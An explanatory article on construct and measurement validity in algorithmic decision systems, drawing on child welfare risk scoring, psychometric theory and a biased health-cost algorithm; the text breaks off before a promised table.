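# Construct and Measurement Validity as a Test of Algorithmic Decision Systems

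## What it means for a decision system to measure what it claims

Construct and measurement validity concern whether a test, score or model measures what its users think it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for mental tests, which use questions to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. Computer scientists have since applied it to decision systems, which are software whose score, label or recommendation informs or makes an institution's decision about a person. Child welfare agencies, benefit offices, courts and hospitals use such systems to rank people by risk, need or likely fraud. Checking validity means testing whether the ranking follows risk, need or fraud, or something else in the institution's records.

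A much-studied case is the child welfare hotline run by the Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges physical or sexual abuse. If the allegation is neglect, truancy or drug use by a parent, the hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out"). These discretionary reports make up about four-fifths of the total, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

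Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has given the workers a score for such reports. The software gathers county records on the people named in a report, such as earlier child welfare cases, jail stays and juvenile probation, and a statistical model turns them into a number from 1 to 20. The number reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Each point on the scale covers five percent of referrals, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the developers' account of the second version (Vaithianathan, Kulick et al., 2019). A child who scores 20 is therefore in the top five percent for predicted chance of removal. A report that names several children gets the highest of their scores. If that score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the worker sees "high-risk protocol" instead of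 the number, and the form defaults to an investigation (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the form defaults to closing the report. Supervisors regularly override both defaults, and investigators never see the score.

### Removal from home and harm to a child

Removal from home and harm to a child are different events. A removal enters the records only if someone reports the family, a worker screens the report in, an investigator finds grounds, and a judge agrees. A child whose neglect nobody notices never appears as a removal, and a judge may remove a child who would have come to no harm at home. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge critics' "valid concerns" that a model of this kind may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the underlying risk.

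Allegheny County DHS has described its screening score in two ways. On one DHS web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the score "estimates the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". On another DHS page with the same title, "the higher the score, the greater the chance of future out-of-home placement". Only the second description matches what the developers trained the model to predict.

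The *construct* is the quantity a system is meant to capture but that nobody can observe directly, here a child's risk of harm. The *intended outcome*, written Y\*, is the event the agency wants to predict, that the child suffers harm. A hotline worker wants to know the outcome if the county does not act, written Y(0). The *label*, Y, is the outcome in the records that developers use to train and test the model, here a court-ordered removal. Y is a *proxy* because it stands in for something unrecorded. The model uses inputs X to produce a *score*, which the worker considers when making a decision D.

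Developers choose the label, and in Allegheny County they have changed their choice. The first version of the AFST also predicted re-referral, which is another call to the hotline about the same child. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped that model partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept phoning. Amanda Coston, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, calls re-referral a "noisy proxy" in an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, because families of color and poorer families attract repeat calls regardless of the real risk to the child.

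The usual test of a model compares its scores with its label. A common summary is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The developers reported an AUC of about 0.76 for the second version of the AFST. So about three times in four, a random child whom a judge later removed from home has a higher score than a random child whom no judge removed.

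A model's predictions of which children officials will remove from their homes can reveal nothing about which children are at risk of harm, as an invented example shows. Take 200 children named in reports. Half belong to families who use public clinics, where staff see them often and report what they see. The other half have private doctors, and the county knows little about them. Suppose 20 children in each half will suffer serious harm, so the risk is 20 percent in both. Officials discover and remove 18 of the 20 in the public-clinic half, but only 2 of the 20 in the private-doctor half. If a model learns from these removals, with type of clinic as its only input, it will predict an 18 percent chance of removal for every child in the public-clinic half and 2 percent for every child in the other.

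The model does well at predicting its label, removal. Pairing each of the 20 removed children with each of the 180 others gives 3,600 pairs. The model ranks the removed child higher in 1,764 pairs, lower in 164, and ties in 1,672. Counting a tie as half, the AUC is 0.72, not far below the AFST's. The model does no better than chance at predicting harm. Pairing the 40 harmed children with the 160 unharmed ones gives 6,400 pairs, of which the model ranks 1,600 correctly and 1,600 incorrectly and ties on the rest, for an AUC of 0.5. Testing the model on new records would not expose this problem, because the test would still use removal as the outcome.

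Real models are less crude than the one in the example (the second version of the AFST weighted 126 variables), and the example does not imply that the AFST is as bad. But no AUC computed on removals can rule that out. The developers knew this, so they also compared scores with hospital records of children's injuries.

### Validity as a condition of justified use

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applies social scientists' vocabulary of validity to algorithmic decision systems. The paper defines a measure, test or model as valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. A predictive algorithm is therefore valid when it predicts the quantity people think it predicts. The paper also requires the model to be accurate where an agency uses it, not only on its training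 data. This definition of validity combines several facets that psychometricians treat separately.

Validity is one of three minimum requirements that Coston and colleagues set for justifying the use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The others are value alignment and reliability. Value alignment means that the system's goals and behavior comply with the collective values of the people it affects and the people who work with it, and it includes fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Reliability means that the system's output stays consistent across users, occasions, conditions and equivalent instruments.

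The paper attaches a question to each requirement. The first is whether the agency can turn the decision into a prediction problem for which its data contain both a measure of the construct and relevant inputs. The second is whether the resulting model fits stakeholders' values, and the third is whether people understand the longer-term consequences of using it, including what happens as the setting changes. If the answer to the first question is no, the agency has no reason to go on to the others. To help agencies answer it, the paper sketches a protocol of questions, one of which is what the agency would ask an oracle who knew the future. A hotline might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year, and the agency can then compare its available labels with that outcome.

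Coston and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they say the categories overlap. The overlap is clearest for reliability. They count a change in the population over time as a threat to reliability, but such a change also threatens accuracy in deployment, which they place under validity. Reliability in the narrower sense of whether a score repeats is easier to separate from validity. A highly unreliable measure cannot be valid, but a measure can be reliable and still invalid, like the clinic model above, which would give the same family the same score every day.

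The paper's most important claim is that validity comes before fairness. Its example is predicting reoffending. Developers of tools for criminal courts commonly train them on re-arrests, because nobody has a record of all crimes. Police arrest people of some races more often than others even for offenses that the groups commit at similar rates, so a model can predict arrests accurately but crime quite inaccurately. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Coston returned to the general problem of algorithms that predict something other than the intended outcome.

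A fairness audit has the same defect if it counts removals instead of harm. One standard check, calibration within groups, tests whether a predicted risk of 18 percent matches an observed rate of 18 percent in every group. The clinic model passes this check perfectly when the outcome is removal. When the outcome is harm, the model is nearly right about the public-clinic children (18 percent predicted, 20 percent harmed) but predicts only a tenth of the actual rate for the private-doctor children (2 percent predicted, 20 percent harmed). An auditor with data only on removals will certify the model as fair.

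Coston and colleagues claim that without validity, assessing value alignment is "quite challenging", though not impossible. This argument is strong for any notion of fairness that compares predictions with outcomes, but weaker for other values on the list. People can decide whether a county should use a parent's mental health records in a score at all, or tell the parent that it did so, without knowing if the score is valid.

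### The assumption that the product works

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many deployed systems do not work, and that the people who debate AI policy seldom ask whether these systems work. Michigan's MIDAS system failed in a way that is clear without any theory of fairness or transparency. It wrongly flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

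Raji and colleagues find that the policy literature widely assumes AI products work, which they call the functionality assumption. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines in which few documents acknowledged that a product might not work as advertised. Research on fairness often looks for a trade-off with accuracy, which presumes that the model without fairness constraints was accurate about the right thing. Audits of hiring software check that protected groups pass at no less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group, but rarely mention whether the software can pick good employees. A right to an explanation, when meant to help people improve their chances next time, is worth little if the model behind the decision doesn't work. Raji and colleagues name exceptions, including the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI in medical software and the draft of the EU's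 AI Act.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines how systems fail, using a repository of AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals helped compile. From more than 800 entries, it selects 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. It then sorts these cases into four classes through repeated tagging and regrouping.

| Class of failure | Kinds within it | A case from the paper |
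|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Software that claims to infer criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | Idaho's formula for Medicaid assistance limits, built after the state threw out two-thirds of its records as faulty |
| Post-deployment failures | Poor robustness; adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police running unsuitable photos in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year |
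| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | ScaleFactor, a start-up that sold AI bookkeeping while human accountants did most of the work |

Functionality in this sense is wider than validity, since a data-entry error or a missing appeals process can ruin a system even when its label is valid. Raji and colleagues mention construct validity by name under practically impossible tasks, where no accessible data could represent the goal. Their main example is predictive policing, since accurate data on when and where crimes occur "does not and will never exist". But they also list the choice of target variable among design decisions. The distinction matters because an agency should rebuild the model if a better label is available, but drop the project if no such label could exist. Coston similarly allows for "no-go issues" in the AI2050 interview,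 and her extreme case is again the prediction of criminality from faces.

The 283 cases show the variety of ways AI systems fail, but not how often they fail. They were selected for failure from a collection of incidents and controversies, so they cannot support the paper's opening statement that deployed AI systems "often" do not work. The cases also end in 2021, and models have become far more capable since. Some of the engineering and robustness failures are therefore more dated than the impossible tasks, because a better model trained on arrests will only get better at predicting arrests.

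### Validity as a property of the evaluation

Coston and Raji were among more than thirty researchers who met at a workshop in Banff, Canada, and produced the working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025). The paper cites the 2022 definition but describes validity as the extent to which an evaluation that relies on proxy outcomes captures the intended properties of a system. It therefore applies validity to the evaluation, whereas the 2022 paper applied it chiefly to the model.

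Running an experiment does not by itself solve the problem with labels. Suppose an agency gives the tool to some workers and not to others, then compares what happens to families. If it measures success by counting re-referrals, the experiment has the same weakness as an AUC computed on re-referrals. Liu and colleagues find validity problems in both kinds of study, and they call the gap between what an agency records and what it cares about *proxy-construct mismatch*.

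They illustrate it with an algorithm that selected patients for a health care program. An initial evaluation used medical costs as its measure of need and found the scores well calibrated across racial groups. Researchers later repeated the evaluation with more direct measures of health and found large racial disparities, because Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients who were equally sick. Liu and colleagues distinguish cases like this one, where a better measure of need was available, from those in which the target is fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behavior.

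Child maltreatment is close to unobservable. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that its true rate is "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine", so a county has no correct answers to check its model against. It can still test whether its conclusions hold under a different proxy, or under different assumptions about how the proxy relates to harm. Liu and colleagues recommend both checks.

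## How psychometrics defines and tests validity

Psychologists had to validate measurements without correct answers to check them against long before county agencies did. They once commonly judged a test by how well its scores correlated with a *criterion*, an outcome they accepted as the thing they cared about. For example, an employer who asks job applicants to manipulate blocks cares only whether the scores predict good work. Anxiety and hostility have no such criterion. A psychiatrist can rate a patient's hostility, but the rating is also fallible and may be no better than the test.

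*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test when no criterion or body of material fully defines the attribute it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl had both sat on an American Psychological Association committee that distinguished four types of validity. Predictive validity is a test's correlation with a later criterion, and concurrent validity is its correlation with a criterion measured at about the same time. Content validity means that the questions fairly sample the material the tester is interested in. Construct validity matters when testers interpret the scores as a measure of such an attribute.

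Their main example is a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But a psychologist who says that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. In the example, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety score highest of four diagnosed groups. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

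Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations its *nomological network*. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. A failed prediction does not show whether the test, the other measure or the theory is wrong. The method also works only among people who accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist includes repressed hostility in aggression and another counts only overt assault, the same evidence can convince the first that a test measures aggression and the second that it does not. Two child welfare officials could disagree in the same way if only one counted chronic neglect as harm.

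Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and show how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that partly requires creativity, creativity accounts for perhaps 36 percent or more of the variation, so its share seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent. The lower bound is tentative, because the test and the task might share something other than creativity.

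Few researchers do this validation work. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the term "construct validity" is widely used but the validity of many popular psychological measures remains unknown.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The network idea did not come with a practical procedure, as Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* points out. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They observe that every score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. For example, when people rate others, they let a general impression affect every rating. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed this "halo effect" in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated 0.63. A researcher cannot separate the two influences with a single trait or a single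 method, so Campbell and Fiske measure several traits by several methods and tabulate all the correlations.

The table below shows two traits from one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's honesty and drive at school, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The values in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is.

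| | Honesty, classmates | School drive, classmates | Honesty, test | School drive, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, classmates | (0.80) | | | |
| School drive, classmates | 0.78 | (0.89) | | |
| Honesty, test | 0.12 | 0.08 | (0.38) | |
| School drive, test | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | (0.36) |

Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. This is called *convergent validity*, and the evidence for it is poor, with correlations of 0.12 for honesty and 0.16 for school drive.

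The remaining requirements concern *discriminant validity*, whether the measures distinguish one trait from another. The correlation between two measures of the same trait should exceed any correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method. School drive barely passes. Honesty fails, because classmates' ratings of honesty correlate more with the test of school drive (0.15) than with the test of honesty (0.12). Measures of the same trait should also agree more than measures of different traits by the same method, and both traits fail this requirement badly. Classmates' ratings of honesty and drive correlate 0.78, which is nearly as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings. The classmates were mostly reporting whether they thought well of a child. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also check whether the traits correlate in the same pattern across methods. They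 conclude that the full table of four traits shows "almost total invalidity".

A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other traits. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The scores provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

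Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways. In child welfare, a county's records are one way of measuring risk. Two risk scores that developers build from the same records may agree because of what the records contain, even if neither reflects the actual danger to children. Hospital injury data offer a more independent comparison, though not a fully independent one if hospital staff also report families to the hotline.

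### From types of validity to arguments about use

By the 1990s many theorists had stopped treating the types of validity as separate. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Evidence about content, criteria and correlations with other tests all contributes to this judgment, so a tester cannot rely on only the most convenient kind.

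Messick names two main threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the measure leaves out part of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something outside the construct affects the scores. For example, a science test written in difficult prose underestimates what poor readers know about science. A child welfare score can have both problems. If it is trained to predict a child's removal from the home, it leaves out harm that nobody reports, and it may rise with a family's use of public services even when the child is in no more danger.

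Messick also included the social consequences of testing in validity, but he counted bad consequences against validity only if one of the two threats produced them. Later writers often drop this restriction. If a test accurately describes a difference between groups and the difference leads to a bad outcome, Messick regarded that as a problem of social policy. He also rejected "consequential validity" as a separate type, because he thought consequences help to establish what scores mean.

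Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, developed a practical way to organize this evidence, called the argument-based approach. Testers write out the claims that lead from a person's performance to a decision, then look for the weakest ones. For the AFST, these claims include that the records are accurate and belong to the right people, that the score would be much the same on another occasion, that children with higher scores are in greater danger of harm, and that sending investigators to those children does more good than sending them elsewhere. The developers' reported AUC shows that higher scores go with more removals, which is not one of these four claims.

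The argument-based approach now shapes the profession's main guidance, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish jointly. The current edition, from 2014, opens with a chapter on validity, which it defines as how far theory and evidence justify a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular purpose. The chapter rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" because a test may support one interpretation and not another. It lists five sources of evidence: the test's content, the way people arrive at their answers, the relations among the test's parts, its relations to other variables, and its consequences.

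The chapter gives the example of a school that uses a mathematics test to decide who is ready for an advanced course. The school needs evidence for six propositions, including that certain skills are prerequisites for the course, that writing ability does not unduly affect the scores, that high scorers do better in the course, and that the school can validly assess success in the course. Strong evidence for one proposition does not make up for missing evidence on another. By the same reasoning, predicting removals very accurately cannot make up for doubts about removal as a measure of harm.

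The three associations are revising the Standards. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists an April session on the part that contains the validity chapter, and AERA and NCME invited their members to comment on the draft changes. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and machine learning.

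### Disputes over the definition

The apparent consensus has critics on two sides. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that theorists have confused what validity is with how researchers find out about it. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Nobody can measure an attribute that does not exist, and if it exists but does not affect the scores, the scores must reflect something else. Correlations cannot establish validity, because a quantity can correlate with an attribute without measuring it, as household income might correlate with harm to children. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores.

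A follower of Cronbach and Meehl can reply that nobody observes this process directly either. A psychologist who claims that anxiety causes the scores on test X must still support the claim with much the same experiments and correlations. The causal definition would also count a score as valid if it depended slightly on danger to the child and overwhelmingly on poverty, because danger would still have some effect on it. Defenders can consistently answer that whether a test measures an attribute is a separate question from how well it does so, but an agency needs to know both before it acts on a score. The causal definition is most useful to an agency as a minimum requirement. The invented clinic model, whose only input was type of clinic, fails this requirement because harm to a child makes no difference to the score.

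The other criticism concerns consequences. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the standard definition combines two separate questions, what the scores mean and whether people should use them for a given purpose. Suppose a state requires students to pass a biology test before they can graduate, and more students stay in school as a result. That increase is not evidence that the test measures knowledge of biology. Even if the test measures it very well, the state would still need other reasons to deny diplomas to students who fail. Cizek adds that nobody has ever produced the integrated judgment of meaning and use that Messick's definition calls for. He would still require evidence for both, but would judge use with methods from program evaluation, such as cost-benefit analysis.

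Messick's best reply is that consequences sometimes reveal a mistake about what the scores mean. Cizek accepts that this happens, though rarely, and describes an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line placed very close to them. The men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to move quickly, and more of them failed. Their higher failure rate suggested that arm length was affecting a test meant to measure packing speed.

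The 2014 Standards similarly state that a difference in hiring rates between two groups does not by itself make an employment test invalid. The difference does count against validity if it arises because, for example, the test's reading section is far harder than the job requires, even when the scores correlate with job performance.

Much of this dispute is about the word "validity", since both sides want evidence on what a score means and on how it is used. But keeping the two kinds of evidence separate is useful for agencies in practice. A county that adopts a score and also investigates more families may discover more harm, even if the score is worthless. If officials treated that result as evidence of validity, they would credit the score for what the extra investigations found.

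### Jacobs and Wallach's seven facets

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this body of theory to computer scientists, who, they argue, often confuse a construct with the numbers that stand for it. Their remedy is to write down a *measurement model*, a statistical statement of how the unobserved quantity relates to the data. The simplest example is height. If *h* is a person's true height and ε the error in a reading, then each reading ĥ is

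ĥ = h + ε.

If measurement errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. Self-reported heights on dating websites violate that assumption, because men exaggerate their height more often, and by more, than women do.

Similar assumptions can do harm in a benefits system. The UK's Universal Credit counted the wages a claimant received within a one-month window as that person's monthly income. Jacobs and Wallach cite a case from Human Rights Watch in which someone receives £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29. The system could treat the £2,000 as one month's wage and reduce the benefit for May. The error would come from the rule for turning payments into monthly income, even though the payments were recorded correctly.

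To test such assumptions, Jacobs and Wallach combine ideas from psychology, education and political science into seven facets of construct validity. *Face validity* means that the scores look plausible. A hotline worker could reasonably distrust a tool that gave a healthy teenager with no county records a higher score than an infant whose siblings a judge had already removed from their home. This check is subjective, but a measure that fails it is unlikely to pass the others.

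*Content validity* means that the measure captures the whole construct and nothing else. People may disagree about what the construct means, as they do about whether harm includes chronic neglect, so developers have to state which meaning they use. They must also choose the right observable quantities and combine them in the right way. For example, the AFST uses the highest score among the children, which treats the family's risk as that of the most endangered child, however many siblings there are.

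*Convergent validity* requires agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably validated ones. A county could compare its scores with experienced clinicians' assessments of the same children. Agreement with another model trained on removals would be weak evidence. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, would probably agree with other scores that treat arrests as crimes.

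*Discriminant validity* requires that a score correlate with measures of another construct only as far as the two constructs are related. Poverty may well be related to harm, so some correlation between a child welfare score and poverty does not prove a fault, but an almost perfect correlation would be suspect. Jacobs and Wallach's example is the health care algorithm that used medical costs to measure need and selected a group of patients of whom only 18 percent were Black. That figure proves little unless we also know what share of the sickest patients were Black.

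Their evidence on *predictive validity* in the same case is stronger. They use the term to mean that scores predict relevant quantities that the developers left out of the measure. Predicted costs failed this test because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not in the same state of health. A child welfare agency could apply the test by checking whether high scores precede emergency visits for injuries.

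*Hypothesis validity* means that the scores agree with what researchers already believe about the construct. If good studies have found that a home-visiting program reduces maltreatment, families who complete it should later score lower than similar families who did not take part. Jacobs and Wallach concede that hypothesis and predictive validity are not clearly distinct, and that some researchers merge the two.

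*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the scores. If a high score leads to an investigation, and the investigation adds entries to a family's file, the next score may be higher even though the child is no less safe.

### Measuring an attribute and forecasting an event

Most psychological tests measure something about a person at the time of testing, whereas a child welfare score forecasts an event. Psychometric theory can still apply to forecasts, as employers have long used tests to predict job performance. If an agency's records contained the intended outcome, Y\*, for everyone, the agency could compare scores with that outcome and would have little need for construct validity. It needs construct validity because it has only a label, which is itself a measurement. *Prediction and Validity* makes the corresponding point about psychological measures, that a measure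 can make useful predictions without showing that it reflects the construct.

A larger difference is in how developers build the model. Psychologists who write test questions from a theory can compare the scores with a criterion afterwards. A flawed criterion makes that comparison unreliable but does not change the scores. A risk model takes its weights from the label, so flaws in the label affect its scores. The contrast is not absolute. Cronbach and Meehl write that the developers of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, first established it by showing that it separated groups of patients from other people.

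Cronbach and Meehl describe a "bootstraps" effect, in which a measure can become better than the criterion that first justified it. For example, people first associated temperature with how hot things felt. They came to trust thermometers over their own skin because different observers agreed on the readings, and because each material melted at a nearly constant reading.

A model trained on removals could likewise rank children by risk of harm better than the removals do, but only if officials missed harmed children, and removed unharmed ones, at the same rates whatever the model's inputs. Their errors would then shift the predicted probabilities without changing the order of the children. This condition is hard to meet. The clinic example breaks it, because the officials' errors depended on the model's only input and the model learned them. As with the thermometer, evidence that a model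 outperforms its criterion has to come from a source other than that criterion.

Borsboom and colleagues' definition is the hardest to apply to forecasts, because harm next year cannot cause a score today. A good forecast need not be a measurement in their sense, even if one treats the model as measuring a present condition, danger in the home, that affects both today's records and later harm. The forecast can also use inputs that danger does not cause, such as a child's age, which may help to predict injury.

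Of the seven facets, face and hypothesis validity apply to risk models almost unchanged, but content validity has to be applied differently. In a psychological test, it requires the questions to cover the construct and nothing else. A prediction model may legitimately use any input that helps, including ones that are not part of the construct, so the requirement applies to its label instead. Jacobs and Wallach already apply it this way to COMPAS when they object to counting arrests as reoffending.

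Convergent validity still means agreement between measures, but the comparison measure must not share the model's label, and ideally not its records either. Discriminant validity needs more reworking. Campbell and Fiske could ask whether a test of honesty was measuring school drive instead, because the two traits were supposed to be distinct. A model that forecasts harm may properly use poverty as a predictor, so a correlation between its score and poverty does not by itself show that the model measures the wrong thing. The agency has to ask whether the model predicts the wrong outcome, and Coston's work on falsifying discriminant validity provides a statistical test for this.

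Predictive validity changes most when it is applied to risk models. Cronbach and Meehl treated it as the correlation between a test and a later criterion. A risk model's AUC on new cases resembles this correlation, but the developers have fitted the model to the same kind of outcome. Jacobs and Wallach therefore separate predictive validity from ordinary testing on new data. For a risk model, evidence of predictive validity has to come from later events other than the label.

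Consequential validity also applies to forecasts, but forecasts raise a problem that measuring someone's height does not. When an agency acts on a prediction, it can change whether the prediction comes true. If an investigator prevents an injury, the child's high score will look like a false alarm. Hotline workers need a prediction of what would happen if they did nothing, Y(0).

Even a perfect forecast of Y(0) would not show whether an investigation helps. The 2014 Standards give the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may correctly predict who will do well in kindergarten. But if the district claims that its policy gives children the greatest benefit, it needs different evidence, because the children it turns away might have gained the most from attending.

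## Whether the label stands for the intended outcome

A validity check begins by comparing the label, Y, with the intended outcome, Y\*.

### A causal diagram of the label

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to show how a label, Y, can differ from the outcome an agency cares about, Y\*. The inputs X, such as a family's county records, affect the decision D, which combines the model's prediction with a worker's judgment. That judgment also depends on information Z that the model lacks, such as what a caller says on the phone. The diagram shows Y\* and Y separately, linked by a measurement model. In many settings D also affects both Y\* and Y, because an investigation can make a child safer and can also lead to a removal.

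Guerdan and colleagues use the term *target variable bias* for systematic differences between the intended outcome and its recorded stand-in, and they identify five sources. *Outcome measurement error* means that Y differs systematically from Y\*, and it can affect any label. The other four matter only when the decision affects the outcome:

- *intervention effects*, where acting on a case changes what happens
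- *selective labels*, where the records contain outcomes only for people who received a particular decision
- *selection bias*, where past decisions depended on X or Z, so the recorded cases are not typical
- *confounding*, where something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome

Measurement error would remain even if a county investigated every family and the investigations changed nothing.

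Developers therefore build two models, whether or not they realize it. The measurement model turns recorded data into an estimate of the intended outcome, Ŷ\*. The prediction model estimates Ŷ\* from the inputs available when a worker makes the decision. If developers train directly on removals, their measurement model is Ŷ\* = Y. They can test the prediction model on new cases, but not the measurement model, because the new cases do not contain Y\* either. The AFST's AUC of about 0.76 is evidence only about its prediction model.

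Researchers often assume, without saying so, that the label stands for the intended outcome. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experimental studies of people making decisions with a model's help. Sixty-six treated the label as the true target, gave people no information that the model lacked, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes. Only one of the other six examined measurement error.

A thought experiment called the Oracle Test can expose a mismatch between the label and the intended outcome before anyone builds a model. Evaluators imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. For example, a hotline worker who knew exactly which children judges would remove from their homes would still know nothing about harm that nobody reports.

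### How label errors distort risk

Suppose that harm and the label are both yes-or-no outcomes. Let *a* be the label's false positive rate, the chance that the records show harm when a child has suffered none. Let *b* be its false negative rate, the chance that the records show no harm when a child has suffered it. The positive labels consist of harmed children whom the records catch and unharmed children whom they wrongly include:

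P(Y=1) = (1 − b) P(Y\*=1) + a [1 − P(Y\*=1)]

Collecting the terms in P(Y\*=1) gives

P(Y=1) = a + (1 − a − b) P(Y\*=1).

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by the same four researchers, applies this equation to people with given inputs and uses separate error rates for each decision.

In an invented example, 10 percent of children in each of two groups suffer harm. In group A, a is 0.01 and b is 0.5. In group B, whose families have more contact with officials, a is 0.05 and b is 0.3. The table shows what happens to 1,000 children in each group.

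| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed children | 100 | 100 |
| Harmed children in the records | 50 | 70 |
| Unharmed children | 900 | 900 |
| Unharmed children wrongly in the records | 9 | 45 |
| All positive labels | 59 | 115 |

The recorded rates are 5.9 percent for group A and 11.5 percent for group B. A model that fits the label perfectly will therefore rate group B as about twice as risky as group A, although the true risk is the same. Group B has 56 more positive labels than group A, and 36 of these are false positives. Even a low false positive rate has a large effect because unharmed children outnumber harmed ones nine to one.

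When the error rates a and b are the same for everyone and a + b is less than 1, errors change the probabilities but not how people rank by risk. With group A's error rates, a true risk of 10 percent appears as 5.9 percent and a true risk of 40 percent as 20.6 percent. If a + b equals 1, the recorded rate is the same at every level of true risk, so the label is useless for telling people's risks apart.

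Statisticians call errors *class-dependent* if their rates depend only on whether the outcome occurred, and *feature-dependent* if they also vary with a person's characteristics. The errors in the earlier clinic example were feature-dependent because officials missed 10 percent of the harmed children in the public-clinic half and 90 percent in the private-doctor half. The false positive rate was zero.

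### Health costs as a label for medical need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of distortion in the health care algorithm mentioned earlier. Large US health systems use this commercial software to choose patients for programs that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

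The software's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its label was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The software did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with both health and costs, and found little wrong with the scores as predictions of cost. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995, and the figures were also close at other scores.

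Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, including transport, work schedules, discrimination and distrust of doctors. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

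To estimate the effect on admissions, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. Among patients the hospital would identify automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

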